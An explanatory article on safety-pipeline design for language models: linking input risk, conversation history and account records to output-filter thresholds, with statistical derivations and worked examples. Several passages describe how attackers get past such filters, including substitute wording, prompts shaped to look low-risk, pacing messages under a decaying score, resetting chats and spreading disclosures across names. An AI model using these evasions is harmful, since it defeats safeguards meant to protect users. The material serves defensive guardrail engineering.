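# Using input risk and conversation context to tighten output filtering in language-model safety pipelines

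## The layers of a safety pipeline and how they can be linked

A safety pipeline is the set of automated checks, or guardrails, around a deployed language model. Some check what the user sends, and others check what the model writes back. Operators install them because the model's training does not always prevent harmful output. A user may attempt a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as usable help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer system.

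In the simplest pipelines, the checks run separately, and the output check applies the same standard whether the question was about pasta or nerve agents. In linked designs, a suspicious prompt or conversation makes the output check stricter, triggers an extra review, or adds more text to the check's input. These designs aim to catch more harmful answers without blocking more harmless ones, but they may treat someone whose innocent question looks suspicious more harshly than the answer warrants.

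### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, though a few might not.

The prompt first goes to an input classifier, a model that scores the prompt before or while the main model answers. It produces an input risk score, which estimates how likely the request is to be harmful or a jailbreak. Harmful content and jailbreaks call for somewhat different detection, since a blunt request for something dangerous involves no trick. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guardrail systems, tests the two separately. In either case, the classifier doesn't see the answer, so it has to rate the question about cleaners on wording and topic, before it is clear whether the model will reply with safety advice or something closer to a recipe.

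In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that checking prompts before they reach the model saves computing, because the model never processes the blocked ones. They add that such a check can struggle when an attacker hides the harmful part inside text that looks benign. It can also block prompts unnecessarily, since a bad prompt often gets a harmless answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave about 2,000 prompts to four models and labelled each stage. They rated 57% of the prompts unsafe but only 45% of the final answers, even though two of the four models had been deliberately modified to suppress refusals.

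The next layer is the main model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. It reads the whole conversation and usually understands it better than a small classifier does, but jailbreaks are designed to fool it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results for the model without its production safeguards and describes them as a measure of one layer only. The model also has no access to information about a user's other conversations unless the operator supplies it. OpenAI addresses this with a separate safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals across conversations.

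Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and a guardrail could check this trace too. Wu and colleagues found traces that spelled out the forbidden material even though the final answer was a refusal. Of the 18 guard models they tested, 14 did best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on traces.

The last check is the output scanner, a model that scores the answer, either when it is complete or as the main model generates it. Because the scanner processes the answer itself, it can distinguish a warning about cleaners from a recipe. Chat services usually display an answer word by word, and *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, notes that a verdict on the finished text comes after the user has already read it. The operator must either hold the answer back until it has been scored or score it as it is generated.

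A scanner that reads only the answer also can't use the question to interpret it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested an earlier Anthropic system and found that attackers got the model to write in substitute terms, which made some answers look innocent without the question.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compress all this into one expression:

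Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

Here P is the prompt, LLM is the main model, and each filter either passes its text unchanged or replaces it with a refusal. A jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past the inner filter, draws a harmful answer from the model and then gets past the outer filter. Xin and colleagues observe that earlier evaluations of jailbreaks had mostly attacked the model without filters, and so probably overstated how well the attacks would work in practice.

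### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier typically gives a text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold. The check blocks or escalates text that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest, so a lower threshold makes the check stricter.

Two rates describe what a threshold does. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests and answers that the check blocks or downgrades. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. How serious the extra false positives are depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. The table uses invented counts for 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

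| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 10) | Harmless requests flagged (of 9,990) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raises recall from 70% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. This catches two more harmful requests but flags 90 more harmless ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 here, so most flags are false positives even when the false-positive rate is low.

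This is why operators often decide how many false positives they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. That is roughly the burden in the table's first row.

This is also why benchmark results need some care. The input-moderation set in *BELLS-O* has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones, a reasonable mix for measuring recall across many kinds of harm. If the table's stricter check kept its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate on that set, it would flag 990 harmful prompts and 3 benign ones. More than 99% of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% in the table. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a benchmark to live traffic if the cases are similar, but precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the F1 score,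 which averages precision with recall, cannot.

A score can also rank cases correctly and still be hard to use. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guard models and finds that Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, is the best on average at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, but falls behind on two sets of prompts once a threshold turns its scores into verdicts. The model that beats it there is the paper's own, so the comparison is not neutral, but ranking cases well is still different from classifying them well at a threshold. This difference matters more for linked designs, which use the score as a quantity. If one check becomes stricter when another outputs 0.6, that score should indicate a consistent level of risk.

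*ProbGuard* (2026) tries to make the risk score meaningful by defining risk as the probability that the model will produce an unsafe response if it continues from its current point. It trains its guard on targets derived from many sampled continuations rather than a single safe-or-unsafe label.

### Llama Guard and what followed it

Much of the current practice of checking both inputs and outputs with one model goes back to Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a general model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. On each run, the guard receives a list of risk categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. Changing only that instruction turns an input classifier into an output scanner. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe"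 as its first word, and the probability of that word is the score.

Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat prompts and responses as two separate moderation tasks. In their example, a user asks an acceptable question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant wrongly suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Meta has since released three more generations of Llama Guard. The latest, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text; NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page dates its release to April 2025. Newer guards have overtaken the series on at least some tests. *TRACE* reports F1 scores on prompts, out of 100, of 40 for the original Llama Guard, 73 for the larger Llama Guard 3, 67 for Llama Guard 4 and 91 for PolyGuard, a competing guard. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions of harm, a problem Inan and colleagues had already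 raised about comparing guards. A guard with a low F1 can also still raise few false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 handle 95% and 93% of cases correctly on a test of over-refusal.

The designs have also changed. WildGuard, from 2024, added a third task, which *ExpGuard* describes as evaluating refusals (*ExpGuard*, 2026). *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a much smaller model that does all three tasks in a single pass and also identifies the type of jailbreak. *PGuard* produces a risk score at every position from the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating each word, instead of using a separate guard. This added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an interface does not have.

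Such a company can instead prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge. Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised guards matched the best general models at spotting harmful content and ran about five times faster. But the general models had higher median jailbreak detection on three of four datasets. The best type of judge may therefore depend on its position in the pipeline.

### Four ways to link the layers

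An estimate of input risk can change the threshold applied to the output, whether anything reviews the output, what the output scanner reads, and what happens after a flag.

The most direct link is to let the input score determine the output threshold. An operator might normally block answers that score 0.8 or more, but lower the threshold to 0.5 whenever the prompt scored at least 0.5. If the question about cleaners scores 0.6, its answer is held to the 0.5 threshold, while an answer about pasta is still held to 0.8. *PGuard* provides separate thresholds for prompts and answers, but these are not linked if both stay fixed.

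Operators can also use the input score to choose which answers to review. Under a tiered gate, the operator blocks high-risk prompts, passes low-risk ones, and reviews the answers to those in between. A homework helper could deliver answers about fractions unchecked but send answers about explosives in mining to the output scanner. This requires an input check with more than two verdicts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a check whose stages return block, allow or escalate along with a confidence score, although the next stage re-examines the prompt rather than the answer. Cascades use the same principle, with a check that needs little compute screening all traffic and sending what it flags to a more accurate check that needs more.

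The text the scanner reads can also vary. A customer-service bot's scanner might receive only the latest reply for routine traffic, but also the twenty messages before it when a prompt is suspicious. Some designs always supply the context. Llama Guard does this when it assesses a response, as does an exchange classifier, which is an output scanner that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In these designs, the scanner reads the input directly and needs no separate input score, so the link is looser than when input risk changes the threshold.

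The risk of the prompt can also determine what happens when an answer is flagged. An operator might only log a borderline answer to a harmless-looking prompt, but if the prompt was high-risk, the same flag could stop the answer partway or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes another alternative to refusal. With an ordinary hard gate, the guard labels the prompt, and a harmful label triggers a fixed refusal. In the advisory version, the pipeline adds the label and an explanation before the prompt, and the main model answers with that warning in its context. The response can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to use a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

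Two layers are linked if the result of one check changes how the other runs or decides, and independent if it doesn't. Write s for the input score and t for the output score. Independent layers block when s reaches one fixed threshold or t reaches another. In the moving-threshold design, the threshold for t falls as s rises. Suppose the question about cleaners scores 0.6, and an answer with more detail than it should have also scores 0.6. Two independent checks with thresholds of 0.8 would let the answer through. The linked pipeline would block it because the prompt's score lowers the output threshold to 0.5. A chemistry-homework answer that also scores 0.6, after a prompt that scored 0.1, passes under both designs. Treating two answers with the same score differently makes sense only if the prompt carries information that the answer's score misses.

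A single-stage guardrail makes one check, on either the input or the output, and the result is final. If that check is an input classifier and it passes the question about cleaners, only the model's own refusal can prevent a dangerous answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system that only partly fits this definition. Its single classifier scores the prompt by itself, then keeps scoring the whole exchange as the model generates the answer. The system therefore checks both the input and the output, and its assessment of the answer depends on the question.

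## Why a risky input should change the output decision

A pipeline that scores both the prompt and the answer needs a rule for combining the two scores into one decision. Doctors face the same problem when they have two imperfect tests for one disease, and much of the arithmetic here comes from medical statistics.

### Blocking on either check, on both, or on a weighted sum

Suppose an input classifier catches 70% of harmful cases, an output scanner catches 80%, and each flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

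If the operator blocks whenever either check fires, a harmful request gets through only when both checks miss it. That happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so recall rises to 94%. Both checks pass a harmless request 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the false-positive rate almost doubles, to 1.99%. If the operator blocks only when both checks fire, the combined recall is the product of the two recalls, and the combined false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates, so both fall. The table applies these rules to 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

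| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful cases blocked (of 10) | Harmless cases blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check alone | 70% | 1% | 7 | 100 |
| Output check alone | 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 |
| Either fires | 94% | 1.99% | 9.4 | 199 |
| Both fire | 56% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 1 |

Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for the two rules that hold even when the errors are related. The either-rule's false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates, which is 2% here. The both-rule's recall can't drop below the sum of the two recalls minus one, which is 50% here.

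False positives accumulate as an operator adds checks that can each block on their own. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the probability that a harmless case passes every check is the product of the separate pass rates. A service that checks the prompt and the answer in each of ten turns runs 20 checks. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, 18% of harmless conversations would be blocked at least once. At a 0.1% rate, 2% would.

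Böttcher and colleagues also show that running the tests one after the other gives the same accuracy as running them together, but uses fewer tests. How many fewer depends on the rule. In the example above, the either-rule requires the output scanner for the 9,893 of 10,000 requests that the input check passes, while the both-rule requires it for only the 107 that the input check flags. HIV testing follows the both-rule. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes giving everyone a sensitive test, then giving those who test positive a more specific one. This is what "serial testing" usually means in medicine. A row of filters that can each block is also serial, but it follows the either-rule, so it raises false positives instead of lowering them.

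*Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* shows this pattern in real test data. It modelled pairs of Chagas disease tests from their individual results among pregnant women in Colombia. When one positive result was enough to flag a case, the pairs had 92.4% to 98.7% recall and false-positive rates of 0.4% to 2.5%. When both tests had to be positive, recall was 86.1% to 96.2% and the false-positive rate was at most 0.3%. The choice of tests to pair also mattered, because five of the six pairs missed just one of 79 infections under the one-positive rule, but their false positives ranged from 3 to 17 among 692 uninfected cases.

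Both rules discard information because they use only whether each check fired. Two near misses pass under either rule, although together they may be more worrying than one score just over the threshold. Combining the scores in a weighted sum avoids this. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists logistic regression among the standard ways to do it. The operator blocks when a × s + b × t exceeds a constant c, where s and t are again the input and output scores, and a and b are positive weights. This is equivalent to blocking when t exceeds (c − a × s) / b, an output threshold that falls as input risk rises.

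### Deriving the moving threshold

Bayes' theorem shows how far the threshold should move. Let p be the probability, judged from the input alone, that the answer will be harmful. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the output score, meaning how many times more probable that score is for a harmful answer than for a harmless one. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

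odds after seeing the output score = p/(1 − p) × L

Now suppose a wrong block costs 1 and a missed harm costs k. If q is the probability of harm after both scores, passing the answer costs kq on average and blocking it costs 1 − q. Blocking is cheaper when kq > 1 − q, which is when the odds exceed 1/k. Substituting the odds from Bayes' theorem gives the linked rule:

block when L > (1/k) × (1 − p)/p

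As p rises, (1 − p)/p falls, so weaker evidence from the answer is enough to justify blocking it. If missing a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (k = 50), the operator should block once the probability of harm passes 1/51, or about 2%. Most answers just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them all does less damage on average than letting them all through.

Psychologists use the same formula to describe how a person should decide whether a faint signal is present. In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive the best cutoff from the prior odds and a ratio of rewards. Setting that ratio to 1/k gives the rule above. In their example, one stimulus is half as likely to appear as the other. To be right as often as possible, an observer should report the rarer stimulus only when the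 evidence for it is at least twice as strong as the evidence for the other.

An operator who can't choose a value for k can get the same kind of rule by fixing the false-positive rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that the best test at a given false-positive rate is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. Their proof compares this rule with any other rule that blocks the same share of harmless cases. Because the shares are equal, the cases that only the ratio rule blocks include as much harmless traffic as the cases that only the other rule blocks. But the likelihood ratio is above the cutoff for every case in the first group and below it for every case in the second, so the first group must contain at least as much of the harmful traffic.

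In a safety pipeline, the evidence is the input score and the output score. If the two scores are independent once we know whether the case is harmful, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the input ratio times the output ratio. Blocking when this product exceeds a constant c means blocking when the output ratio exceeds c divided by the input ratio, so the output threshold falls as the input ratio rises. An operator willing to block, say, 0.1% of harmless traffic should therefore accept a higher false-positive rate on riskier inputs and a lower one on safer inputs.

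The mathematics doesn't determine k, and Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to balance the two kinds of error. They compared this choice to a court's, where whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and the danger to the community.

Designers of guards often decide indirectly how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block when they choose a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) evaluates classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records and picks what it calls the optimal threshold with the Youden index, which maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. That puts the cutoff at the score where the likelihood ratio L is 1, meaning that harmful and harmless records are equally likely to receive that score. On an evenly split test set, this treats the two errors as equally bad. On traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful,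 it is the right cutoff only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The paper also gives a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful record, so that the classifier misses none of them. *ReGA* (2025), which rates safety from a model's internal states, suggests a threshold that accepts every safe input in its training set. This prioritises avoiding false positives.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt filter, blocks at a harm probability of 0.25 by default. If that probability were accurate on live traffic, the cutoff would imply k = 3. The default was chosen for its validation performance, and according to the paper, operators can adjust it to the attacks they expect. Such an adjustment changes the threshold for all prompts at once, whereas the linked rule changes it case by case.

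### A worked example with three tiers

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose k = 50 and an input classifier sorts a million requests into three tiers: low risk (97%), middle risk (2.9%) and high risk (0.1%). Output scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless answers and 3 for harmful ones. The likelihood ratio at score x is then e^(3x − 4.5), so the threshold for a required ratio L is 1.5 + ln(L)/3.

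| | Low-risk tier | Middle tier | High-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Harmful cases | 97 | 58 | 50 |
| Harmless cases | 969,903 | 28,942 | 950 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to block | 200 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Output threshold | 3.27 | 2.27 | 1.18 |
| Harmful cases blocked | 38 | 45 | 48 |
| Harmless cases blocked | 529 | 339 | 114 |
| Share of harmless cases blocked | 0.05% | 1.2% | 12% |

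The linked thresholds catch 131 of the 205 harmful cases, or 64%, and block about 980 harmless ones, or 0.1%. The next table compares other policies with roughly the same number of false positives.

| Policy | Harmful cases blocked (of 205) | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole high-risk tier and never check answers | 50 (24%) | 950 |
| Block the high-risk tier, plus any other answer above 4.0 | 74 (36%) | 980 |
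| Check every answer against one threshold, 3.10 | 95 (46%) | 980 |
| Check only the upper two tiers, against one threshold, 1.84 | 95 (46%) | 980 |
| Linked thresholds | 131 (64%) | 980 |

The second policy, the either-rule, does worse than the output scanner alone. Blocking the whole high-risk tier uses up 950 of the 980 allowed false positives, so the output threshold outside that tier has to be very high. A finer input score would allow a narrower block and a better result, but the two checks would still share one limit on false positives. The fourth policy matches the single threshold while scanning only 3% of answers, though the exact tie is a coincidence of these numbers. It also lets through every harmful answer in the low-risk tier.

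Holding false positives equal puts the single threshold at a slight disadvantage, because its best setting at k = 50 is 3.03. Even at that setting, the combined loss from misses and wrong blocks is about 6,470 units, compared with 4,670 for the linked thresholds.

The required ratio in the high-risk tier is below 1. At p = 5%, the probability of harm is already above the 2% cutoff before the output scan runs, so the system blocks the answer unless the scan suggests it is harmless. The scan releases 88% of the harmless answers in this tier, whereas an input filter with the same cutoff would block them all.

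Harmless users in this tier still do much worse than under a single threshold, which would block about one of the 950. The linked rule blocks 114, and a harmless user in this tier is about 220 times as likely to be blocked as one in the low-risk tier. About 30% of the blocks in this tier stop a harmful answer, compared with 7% in the low-risk tier. The formula does not account for the unfairness of treating harmless users differently. An operator who cares only about total errors will accept this trade, but one who thinks a toxicology student deserves the same treatment as someone asking for a recipe may not.

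The gain also depends on how good the scanner is, because a better scanner leaves less for the input score to add. If the two distributions were 4 apart instead of 3, the linked thresholds would catch 86% and a single threshold with the same false-positive rate would catch 78%, an advantage of 8 percentage points instead of 18.

So far, the example has assigned no loss to the scan. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to decide, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the version that assigns losses to the choice. In a safety pipeline, declining to decide means sending the case for review. Suppose a review never errs and has a loss of c, again measured in wrong blocks. The expected loss is kp for passing, 1 − p for blocking and c for reviewing, so review has the lowest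 expected loss when p lies between c/k and 1 − c. With k = 50 and c = 0.05, that range is 0.1% to 95%. The operator would pass the low-risk tier, review the other two, and block outright only above 95%.

A tiered gate runs the second check only when the first result falls in a middle band. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the medical counterpart, "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. The band widens as the loss from running the second check falls. In the worked example, the imperfect output scan is worth running on the low-risk tier if the loss from running it is less than about 0.0014 times the loss from a wrong block, which may well be true of automated scans. This is one reason to run at least a minimum scan on low-risk inputs.

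### When both scores share the same evidence

All these figures depend on the two checks making errors independently. But two classifiers trained on similar data may well misclassify the same cases, such as a chemistry question full of alarming words or a harmful request in a language neither handles well.

Fanshawe and colleagues show how shared errors affect the result of combining two tests, using records of 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had 90% recall and a 9.9% false-positive rate. If the errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would have given 99% recall and 18.9% false positives. The actual figures were 90% and 13.6%. The second test found no additional cancers because the one patient with cancer missed by the first test tested negative again. Only ten patients had cancer, so the recall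 figure is very uncertain, but the false-positive figure is based on 1,299 people without cancer.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary paper on a disease of sheep, gives the correction for correlated checks. If the two checks' results have covariance v among harmful cases, the either-rule's recall falls by v and the both-rule's recall rises by v. With recalls of 70% and 80%, v can be as high as 14 percentage points, which would leave the either-rule with 80% recall, no better than the output scanner alone.

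Similarly, shared errors on harmless cases lower the false-positive rate of the either-rule and raise that of the both-rule. The both-rule is especially sensitive. If two checks each have a 1% false-positive rate and are independent, the both-rule's rate is 0.01%. A correlation of just 0.1 between their results on harmless cases raises it to about 0.11%. Multiplying two published false-positive rates could therefore give a badly wrong estimate, so operators need to measure how the checks behave together.

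The Bayesian rule can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a prompt lands in the high-risk tier because it mentions a poison, and the output scanner gives the answer a likelihood ratio of 10 because it mentions the same poison. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises the probability of harm from 5% to 34%. But if the scanner reacted only to the word that had already put the prompt in that tier, the probability should stay at 5%. The likelihood ratio L should therefore compare harmful and harmless answers *to prompts with that input score*. L equals 1 for a scanner that only repeats the input classifier's result.

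In the worked example, this mistake leads the filter to block more harmless users. Suppose harmless answers in the high-risk tier score 1 on average instead of 0 because their topics sound dangerous, while harmful answers still average 3. If the operator keeps the threshold of 1.18, the filter blocks 43% of the tier's harmless users instead of 12%. Recomputing the threshold from the correct distributions raises it to 1.52, which corrects the double counting but still blocks 30%. The scanner has also become worse at separating harmful from harmless answers in the tier where this matters most. Fitting the weights to both scores together, as logistic regression does, can reduce the weight on repeated evidence, but it needs labelled examples that have both scores, including cases where neither check fired.

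*ReGA* has a related problem, though it doesn't multiply anything. It judges a conversation safe only if both the prompt alone and the completed conversation pass, so the prompt counts twice. It scores the conversation as the lower of the two results, which keeps two moderately suspicious results from combining into a severe one. But if the prompt fails, a harmless answer can't make the conversation pass. Under the Bayesian rule it can, because a reassuring answer has a likelihood ratio below 1 and lowers the odds of harm.

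### Miscalibrated scores, adaptive attackers and scanners that read the prompt

The rule requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 5% of cases assigned p = 0.05 are harmful. A classifier's raw score often isn't calibrated for the traffic it filters. If half the training examples were harmful and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm on that data, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of harm under 1%.

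p must also refer to the answer. An input classifier usually estimates whether the *prompt* is harmful, and the main model refuses many harmful prompts. If a prompt has a 50% chance of being harmful and the model complies with 4% of such prompts, p is about 2%. Using 50% instead would make the output check far too strict for a model that refuses well.

Such errors can make filtering decisions much worse. If the operator in the worked example estimated the middle tier's risk at 2% instead of 0.2%, the threshold there would fall from 2.27 to 1.49. The scanner would catch about ten more harmful answers but block about 1,600 more harmless ones. That is nearly 170 wrong blocks for each extra catch, well above the limit of 50 set by k = 50. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated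 probabilities contain errors, and it proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A safety team could similarly start with the formula's threshold for each tier and then tune it on labelled traffic.

*ProbGuard* trains a guard to estimate the probability of an unsafe continuation, with the aim of producing calibrated estimates directly. It reports that six kinds of jailbreak each succeeded at most 1% of the time when the guard had seen only the first ten steps of the answer. This is evidence that the guard stops attacks, but the linked rule also requires accurate estimates on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

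Even a perfectly calibrated p describes only past traffic, and attackers can change their prompts to look safer. In the worked example, the scanner catches 97% of harmful answers in the high-risk tier but only 40% in the low-risk tier. If every attacker wrote prompts that landed in the low-risk tier, overall recall would fall to 40%, below the 46% that a single threshold catches. The linked thresholds lose their advantage once about three-quarters of the harmful cases in the upper tiers have moved to the low-risk tier. The operator could raise its estimate of p for the low-risk tier, which would lower the threshold there, but only after noticing harm that the checks had missed.

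Neyman and Pearson's theorem gives the best test against one specified alternative, and they show that this test may not be the best against another. Blunt requests and disguised ones are different alternatives in this sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a single test that is best against both. A threshold tuned to last month's mix of requests can work poorly against a technique that appears next month. A jailbreak that gets past the input classifier also makes the output check more lenient, which wouldn't happen if the two layers were independent.

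Some scanners, called exchange classifiers, read the prompt along with the answer, so they may already detect most of what the input classifier detects. If an exchange classifier produced an accurate probability of harm from the whole exchange, the right policy would be a fixed cutoff at 1/(1 + k), and lowering that cutoff for risky prompts would count the prompt's risk twice. Real exchange classifiers are imperfect, so a separate input model may still detect something they miss, but the adjustment should be smaller than for a scanner that reads only the answer.

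By contrast, information from outside the exchange can change the decision. Suppose the classifier estimates a 0.5% probability of harm, and the account's history makes the odds of harm ten times those for an average user with the same exchange. The probability rises to 4.8%, above the 2% cutoff for k = 50, so the operator should block an answer that it would deliver to an average user.

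## Estimating risk from a prompt, a conversation and an account

The linked rule needs a risk estimate before the output scan, and the latest prompt is only one source for it. If the user asking which household cleaners give off poisonous gas wrote ten minutes earlier that they wanted to hurt a flatmate, the same question is much riskier. That earlier message might instead be in a separate conversation, which an input classifier doesn't normally read. The account might also have a record of similar requests going back months.

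| Evidence | What it can add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | Topic and wording of the present request | No history |
| Whole conversation | Gradual escalation, or a request split across messages | Empty at the start of every new chat |
| Earlier conversations | Intent that the user revealed elsewhere | The operator has to store and link sensitive information |
| Account record | Repeated violations, or a verified profession | Little bearing on the present request |

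The main model already reads the whole conversation, but safeguards that work in short conversations can become less reliable in long ones, as OpenAI acknowledged according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, including over longer interactions. A separate score for the session is still useful because it doesn't rely on the main model noticing the pattern.

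### A running score with decay

A check that scores one message at a time can't add up mild suspicion. If its threshold is 0.8 and a user sends message after message scoring 0.6, it passes all of them. The simplest remedy is a running score:

L_t = λL_(t−1) + s_t

Here s_t is the score of the message at turn t, and L_t is the session risk after that turn (not the likelihood ratio L from the previous section). The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous session risk carries over. If λ = 0.9 and each message scores 0.6, the session risk rises from 0.6 to 1.14, 1.63, 2.06, 2.46, 2.81 and 3.13. With a threshold of 3, the session crosses it at turn 7, although the seventh message is no more suspicious than the first.

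λ also determines how long suspicion lasts. A message's contribution halves every ln(0.5)/ln(λ) turns, which is about 6.6 turns when λ is 0.9. If the user switched to messages scoring 0 after turn 7, the total would take another 11 turns to fall below 1.

| λ | Turns for a contribution to halve | Turn at which 0.6 per message reaches 3 | Highest total at 0.1 per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | Never | 0.5 |
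| 0.9 | 6.6 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | Never | 5 | No limit |

The last column represents a harmless user whose messages look slightly suspicious. Without decay (λ = 1), this user would reach the threshold at turn 30 just by continuing the conversation. With λ = 0.9, the total never exceeds 1. But decay also makes it easier for attackers to stay under the threshold. At λ = 0.9, a user whose messages each score 0.3 or less never reaches it, and a user who sends two harmless messages after every suspicious one keeps the total below about 2.2. Attackers can also reset the total to zero by opening a new chat.

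Under Bayes' theorem, likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If s_t were the logarithm of a message's likelihood ratio and the messages were independent evidence of a fixed intent, λ should be 1, meaning no decay, and innocent messages would lower the total because their scores would be negative. Ordinary classifier scores run from 0 to 1 and can't lower the total, so decay is needed to bring it down. Decay also limits double counting when ten messages in a row mention the same poison.

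A running score still depends on the classifier finding something suspicious in individual messages. If a user splits a request into pieces that each score 0.05, the total at λ = 0.9 can't exceed 0.5. To catch this, the pipeline has to assess the pieces together as one request.

### How the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework works

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). Under their definition, a conversation qualifies if it breaks a policy as a whole, every turn scores below the single-turn threshold, and a score that uses the history would flag it. For example, a user might split a forbidden procedure into ordinary technical questions, or ask separately about a person's employer, neighbourhood and daily schedule. Other users might reframe a refused request until the model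 complies, move gradually from routine help to a harmful goal, or plant misleading instructions early in the chat to affect later answers.

The framework computes three signals after each turn. One of them, semantic drift, measures how far the conversation has moved from where it began. To calculate it, the framework converts the user's opening intent and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then subtracts the cosine similarity of the two embeddings from 1 and divides the result by 2, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Mishra and colleagues treat drift as weak evidence on its own, since harmless conversations also drift, for example from recipes to tax advice.

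Another signal tracks how much sensitive information the model has given out. The framework finds people, organisations and places in the model's answers and records which facts the answers reveal about each one. Each fact adds a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The framework multiplies the total weight for each person or organisation by the square of the share of known fields that the answers have filled, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the maximum possible weight.

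Suppose a person's profile has six fields, and the operator rates name, employer and role as public, location and schedule as confidential, and contact details as restricted. After the model gives the three public facts, the signal is 0.15 × 0.5² / 0.90, or about 0.04. Adding location and schedule raises it to 0.42. Because the share of fields revealed is squared, a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts.

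A weakness of the formula, however, is that its denominator grows with every new name. If the model then mentions a second person by name only, the signal falls from 0.42 to 0.21, even though the user still has all five facts about the first. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread disclosures across many names to keep the signal low. They also suggest optional decay to keep very long sessions manageable. But decay suits suspicion better than disclosure, because a user who has collected five facts about someone still has them after an hour of unrelated questions.

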